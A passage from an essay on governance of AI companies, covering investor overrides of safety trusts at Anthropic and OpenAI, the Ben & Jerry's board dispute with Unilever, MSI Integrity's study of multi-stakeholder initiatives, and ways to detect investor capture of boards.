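There must be some way to remove the people who guard the rules. Trustees who choose their own successors could become careless, corrupt or attached to a mistaken theory of AI safety, and Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's Class T share has no expiry date. According to Fortune, research on what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI concluded that Anthropic's model was better because investors could end the trust. Investors may also offer more money if they know they can escape a disastrous board.

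Investors with this power are most likely to agree to use it when guardians cost them a lot of money, so the override would work better against cautious guardians than negligent ones. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and the trust's directors block a dangerous model, which reduces that value by $300 billion. Every shareholder loses a fifth of their investment and has the same reason to vote against the trust. If the trustees instead appoint unqualified friends to the board, the share price may barely move for years, and few shareholders will bother to vote.

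The override can influence trustees even if investors never vote on it. Trustees who know that 80 percent of shareholders oppose them may give way to avoid losing the last 5 percent needed for an override. A higher threshold reduces this pressure but also makes it harder to remove trustees who deserve to go. Anthropic planned to raise the threshold as its technology advanced, which would have strengthened both effects when the trustees' decisions mattered most.

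OpenAI's rules return less power to investors, who can remove a director but must let the Foundation choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain objects that investors could still use this power to punish directors who put the mission first. The concern is reasonable, especially if a director wants to keep the job, but removing one director does less damage than abolishing the body that chooses the board.

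A company could separate the power to seek a trustee's removal from the power to choose a successor. Shareholders with 20 percent of the stock, or a recognised group of employees or users, could ask a court to remove a trustee for misconduct, neglect or incapacity, but not for a release decision they disagreed with. A public panel, rather than the remaining trustees or investors, would fill the empty seat.

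Courts are slow, and trustees can do their job badly without breaking a rule, so shareholders could keep an override that replaces all the trustees but leaves the trust and its share in place. It should require a majority of outside shareholders and the public panel's consent, with six months between the first vote and the final one. The existing trustees would keep their powers during those months, so investors could not use the override to rush out a model the board had just stopped.

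## Checking representatives and detecting capture

A panel that can replace bad trustees still has to identify them. Directors whose job is to protect other people from investors can fail by giving investors what they want, or by using their power so badly that they hurt both the company and the cause they serve. A remedy for one failure can make the other worse. For example, if nobody can dismiss a director, the director is harder to intimidate but also harder to correct.

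*Investor capture* means that investors control decisions that the rules assign to other stakeholders. It can happen without bribery if representatives lack the time, money or information to oppose a company.

### Forty bodies that set standards for companies

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs), which set voluntary standards for companies or governments. They include FSC, Fairtrade International and, in the technology industry, the Global Network Initiative. MSI Integrity is a research group that grew out of a clinic at Harvard Law School. Over ten years, its staff interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, and observed meetings. They asked whether each feature of the initiatives protected *rights holders*, the people whose lives the standards are meant to improve, such as farm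 workers and people living near mines.

Companies and civil society groups both sat on nearly all the governing bodies. Only 13 percent included people from the affected populations, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity argues that charities are a poor substitute for these people. Charities have less money than companies, often disagree with one another, and usually need companies' support to pass a reform. A company that dislikes a proposal can prolong the discussion until the charities run out of staff time.

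Enforcement was weak too. Most of the initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. MSI Integrity examined the monitoring procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives and found none that dealt with the full range of obstacles to speaking up, such as reprisals or the lack of an interpreter. Of the 18 initiatives that could discipline members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Members could also leave rather than fix a problem. Of the 27 initiatives with a complaints procedure, seven disclosed specific outcomes and only three required anyone to ask victims what remedy they wanted.

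MSI Integrity concluded that multistakeholder initiatives (MSIs) are useful for learning and building trust but do not protect human rights, and that governments should regulate as well. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where the research began, published a reply, *Rethinking MSIs*, subtitled "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast". The reply was part of a series of critical perspectives that MSI Integrity had helped to launch (Evans and Ostrow, 2020).

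Much of the study's evidence concerns the initiatives' rules rather than their effects. An initiative with a poor complaints procedure may still have improved working conditions, and the study does not compare member companies with similar companies that never joined. But the initiatives could rarely show that they had helped. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on rights holders in the previous five years.

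The findings also come from bodies that companies join voluntarily. A company cannot leave its own board, so a director with a vote under the charter has more power than a charity on a standards committee. That director would still have less money and information than the executives.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

In Fried and Reiter's account, Ben & Jerry's is the leading example of guardians who used their power badly. After Unilever bought the company in 2000, the Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, including the chief executive's. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and could be removed only by a majority of their own group.

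These directors oversaw the social mission and controlled the company's charitable giving. They could also block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive, who directed the staff and the budget.

The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever then agreed to keep it open. If their account is accurate, they protected a town that had no vote.

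In July 2020 the directors of Ben & Jerry's, led by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli law did not allow the local licensee, Avi Zinger, to refuse sales there while selling elsewhere in Israel. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the directors' wishes. The staff who ran the website reported to the chief executive, so the directors sent their own statement to NBC.

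Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so he no longer needed a licence that the directors could revoke.

The directors then sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose in consultation with the company, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. Unilever rejected the first groups she chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had missed payments and censored their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring them.

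### How the owner replaced the directors

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which forced Mittal and two others to leave. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of business integrity. The remaining independent directors resigned instead, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

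Ben & Jerry's gave its charitable foundation about $5 million a year until Unilever stopped the money in June 2025, saying that the trustees resisted basic oversight. Unilever's auditors had found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, according to *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026). Mittal, for example, was a trustee of the foundation while it supported a nonprofit she ran. The foundation had to leave its office in July 2026. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that it plans to suspend operations on 31 December unless a court rules in its favour. In *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026), Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

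On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The two claims he left intact are about missed payments. Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said the company had added the directors improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

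According to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), the new directors have backgrounds in social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Those backgrounds don't suggest hostility to the mission, but a better test of the directors' independence will come when they want to say something Magnum dislikes.

In September Magnum called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The companies have asked the court to dismiss her case.

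### Fried and Reiter's argument against guardians

Directors chosen by investors can lose their seats if they destroy the company's value. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because guardians answer only to one another. A company also cannot easily reward guardians for doing well, since nobody can measure a benefit to society as precisely as a profit, and guardians may keep their jobs even after a costly mistake. Fried and Reiter therefore worry that guardians may do too much as well as too little.

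They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of their mission, and they cite Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as examples. They therefore expect any company that installs guardians in the future to adopt an investor override, as Anthropic did.

Two crises are too few to show how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's had operated under the arrangement for about 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI for nearly five, which averages one crisis every 13 years. But if the risk was constant, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly one every five years and one a century.

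The harm to investors is real but hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing financial results then. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities because of the announcement, which is clearer evidence of harm.

Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not cover the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The governing documents listed 11 priorities, mostly about sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and called the mission "nonpartisan". Ben & Jerry's had also sold ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. But the mission statement also promised to eliminate injustices in "international communities", and the agreement allowed the objectives to evolve if they stayed consistent with the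 historical mission. The directors could reasonably have read the mission more broadly than Fried and Reiter do.

The directors also got part of what they wanted, because Zinger did not receive the English trademarks and the settlement promised money to causes they supported. They failed completely to keep ice cream out of the territories, but they partly succeeded if their aim was to take a public stand. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

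Unilever's control of operations and finance may explain the outcome better than the directors' lack of accountability does. Directors elected by customers would have lost the same dispute if they had held the same limited powers. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, because its guardians had full legal control, though they lacked the practical power of Microsoft and the staff.

Ben & Jerry's is therefore good evidence that guardians can cost an owner a great deal, but weaker evidence that guardians defeat their own missions because nobody can remove them.

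### Would removable representatives have done better?

Suppose Ben & Jerry's workers and dairy farmers had elected the nine independent directors. Because their income depended on sales, they might have told the directors to drop the boycott, or dismissed them. If politically active customers had been the voters, they might instead have re-elected the directors with a larger majority. Recall makes directors follow their voters, so it prevents a reckless decision only if the voters think it is reckless. The people in Israel and the West Bank whom the boycott affected most directly would probably have had no vote in either case.

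A constituency would have helped more after the directors left, because voters could have chosen the successors and the owner would have had no reason to fill the seats itself. An owner would also find it harder to dismiss an elected director as someone pursuing a private cause.

Recall works best against both too little and too much caution when either would harm the voters. The twenty hospitals that own the medical-notes developer would suffer if their directors approved an unsafe model or bankrupted the company by rejecting every update. Employees with stock would lose money from too much caution but might gain from too little. A randomly selected public panel has the opposite weakness, because its members would lose little if a useful product were delayed.

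### Making a recall fair

A recall should be hard enough that a company can't easily organise one against a director who is about to vote no, but easy enough that the director can't ignore the voters. Suppose 12,000 data labellers are entitled to vote, and a director wins with 3,000 of the 5,000 votes cast. Signatures from 10 percent of the electorate, or 1,200 people, could start a recall. To succeed, the recall would need a majority of the votes cast and at least 3,001 votes, one more than the director originally won.

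This stops a small faction from taking advantage of a low turnout. Because the constituency has already cast 3,000 votes for one candidate, this also avoids a target like Facebook's 30 percent, which users never came close to reaching. An independent organiser should keep the signatures secret from the contractors who give labellers their work. The director should keep voting until the count is over, so that nobody can use a recall to push through a release.

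### Votes, reasons and safety evidence

Voters cannot judge a director whose votes are secret. But publishing votes lets investors see whom to reward or punish. A secret ballot makes it hard for them to check whether a threat or bribe worked. A company could publish directors' votes on releases, vetoes and cuts to safety testing within 30 days of each vote, and let directors hold private trial ballots beforehand.

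Each director should also publish brief reasons for their decisions, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023. Some safety evidence would help attackers if published, so someone outside management should decide what to withhold. Otherwise, executives could hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a security risk.

Directors need to see that evidence for themselves, because an executive's summary may leave out a failed test even if everything in it is true. Representatives should be able to read the raw results, question the people who ran the tests without a manager present, and order a test to be repeated. If the results arrive less than ten working days before a vote, the board should postpone the vote. The company should also promise not to punish staff who speak to directors, since the farm and factory workers in MSI Integrity's study had good reason to fear reprisals.

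### Staff, money and audits

Representatives who depend on the company for staff and money can lose both when they oppose it. In 2022 Ben & Jerry's directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. A laboratory could give its representatives $10 million a year for their own researchers, lawyers and tests, and deposit three years of funding in advance in an account it cannot freeze. The annual cost would be less than 0.1 percent of a $12 billion annual budget. The researchers should work for the representatives, because an employee on loan from the company may hope to return to a good job there.

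Representatives with their own money need an auditor too. Unilever funded the Ben & Jerry's foundation and also audited it during a bitter dispute. The trustees could see the audit as an attack, and Unilever could cite their resistance as a reason to stop paying. The company and the representatives should agree on an auditor before any dispute, and a court should choose one if they cannot. The auditor should also make unannounced checks on whether the company gives directors complete evidence and obeys their vetoes.

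### Who can go to court

The 2000 merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches. But Castel ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The company's chief executive owes the job to the owner, so has little reason to sue it. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

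An AI company's charter should therefore say who may sue to enforce each power. Representatives need the right to sue in their own names, and they should keep it after being removed if they are challenging the removal. The company should pay the costs of a reasonable claim, and the charter should let a court suspend a disputed rule or release while it decides the case.

Constituents may need to sue if their representatives won't. MSI Integrity describes schemes in which companies write labour standards into binding contracts that workers can enforce. A laboratory could use similar contracts to give data labellers an enforceable right to elect a director and see that director's voting record.

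### Signs of capture

A captured board can look much like a competent one from outside. Each of the following signs also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| **A seat stays empty for months** | Good candidates are scarce | Whether anyone rejected a proposed candidate, and whether the empty seat changed close votes |
| **The same people sit on both boards** | They share information quickly | Whether they have ever overruled the company, and whether they meet without executives |
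| **Nobody uses a veto** | Executives fix problems before the vote | Records of releases that the company delayed or changed after an objection |
| **Information arrives late** | The tests finished late | When executives received the same results, and whether delays cluster before disputed votes |
| **Management chose the trustees** | A new body has no members to choose the first ones | Who chose their successors, and whether the trustees have opposed management |
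| **The owner changes who may serve** | A long-serving board needs new people | Whether the rule covers the owner's appointees, and whether it mainly removes critics |

Ben & Jerry's new nine-year term limit is an example of the last sign. It covered only the independent directors and counted past service, so it immediately removed the chair who was suing. Nine years is a common maximum, and Magnum could reasonably want new directors, but these details make that explanation less convincing. They do not settle whether Magnum had the right to change the rule.

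An unused veto is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a safety committee has approved 20 releases in a row. If 5 percent of releases deserve a veto, a competent and honest committee still has a 36 percent chance of seeing none that do. A captured committee would approve all 20. Someone who initially saw a 25 percent chance of capture should now put it at about 48 percent:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.95^{20}} \approx 0.48$$

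That justifies asking for the committee's records, but it doesn't show that investors control the committee. If the records show that the committee made executives repeat tests or add safeguards, its threat of a veto was probably working. If they show that the committee approved every request on the day it arrived, the suspicion of investor control becomes much stronger.

The same caution applies to the Anthropic board seat that the trust had left empty for at least five months by late October 2026. The trustees may have wanted a careful search while the company prepared its listing. The trust's minutes could show whether they had chosen someone whom founders or investors opposed, and the board's minutes could show whether any vote split three to three while the seat was empty. At OpenAI, the overlap between the two boards is public, but outsiders would need the safety committee's records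 to learn whether it has ever made the company change a release.
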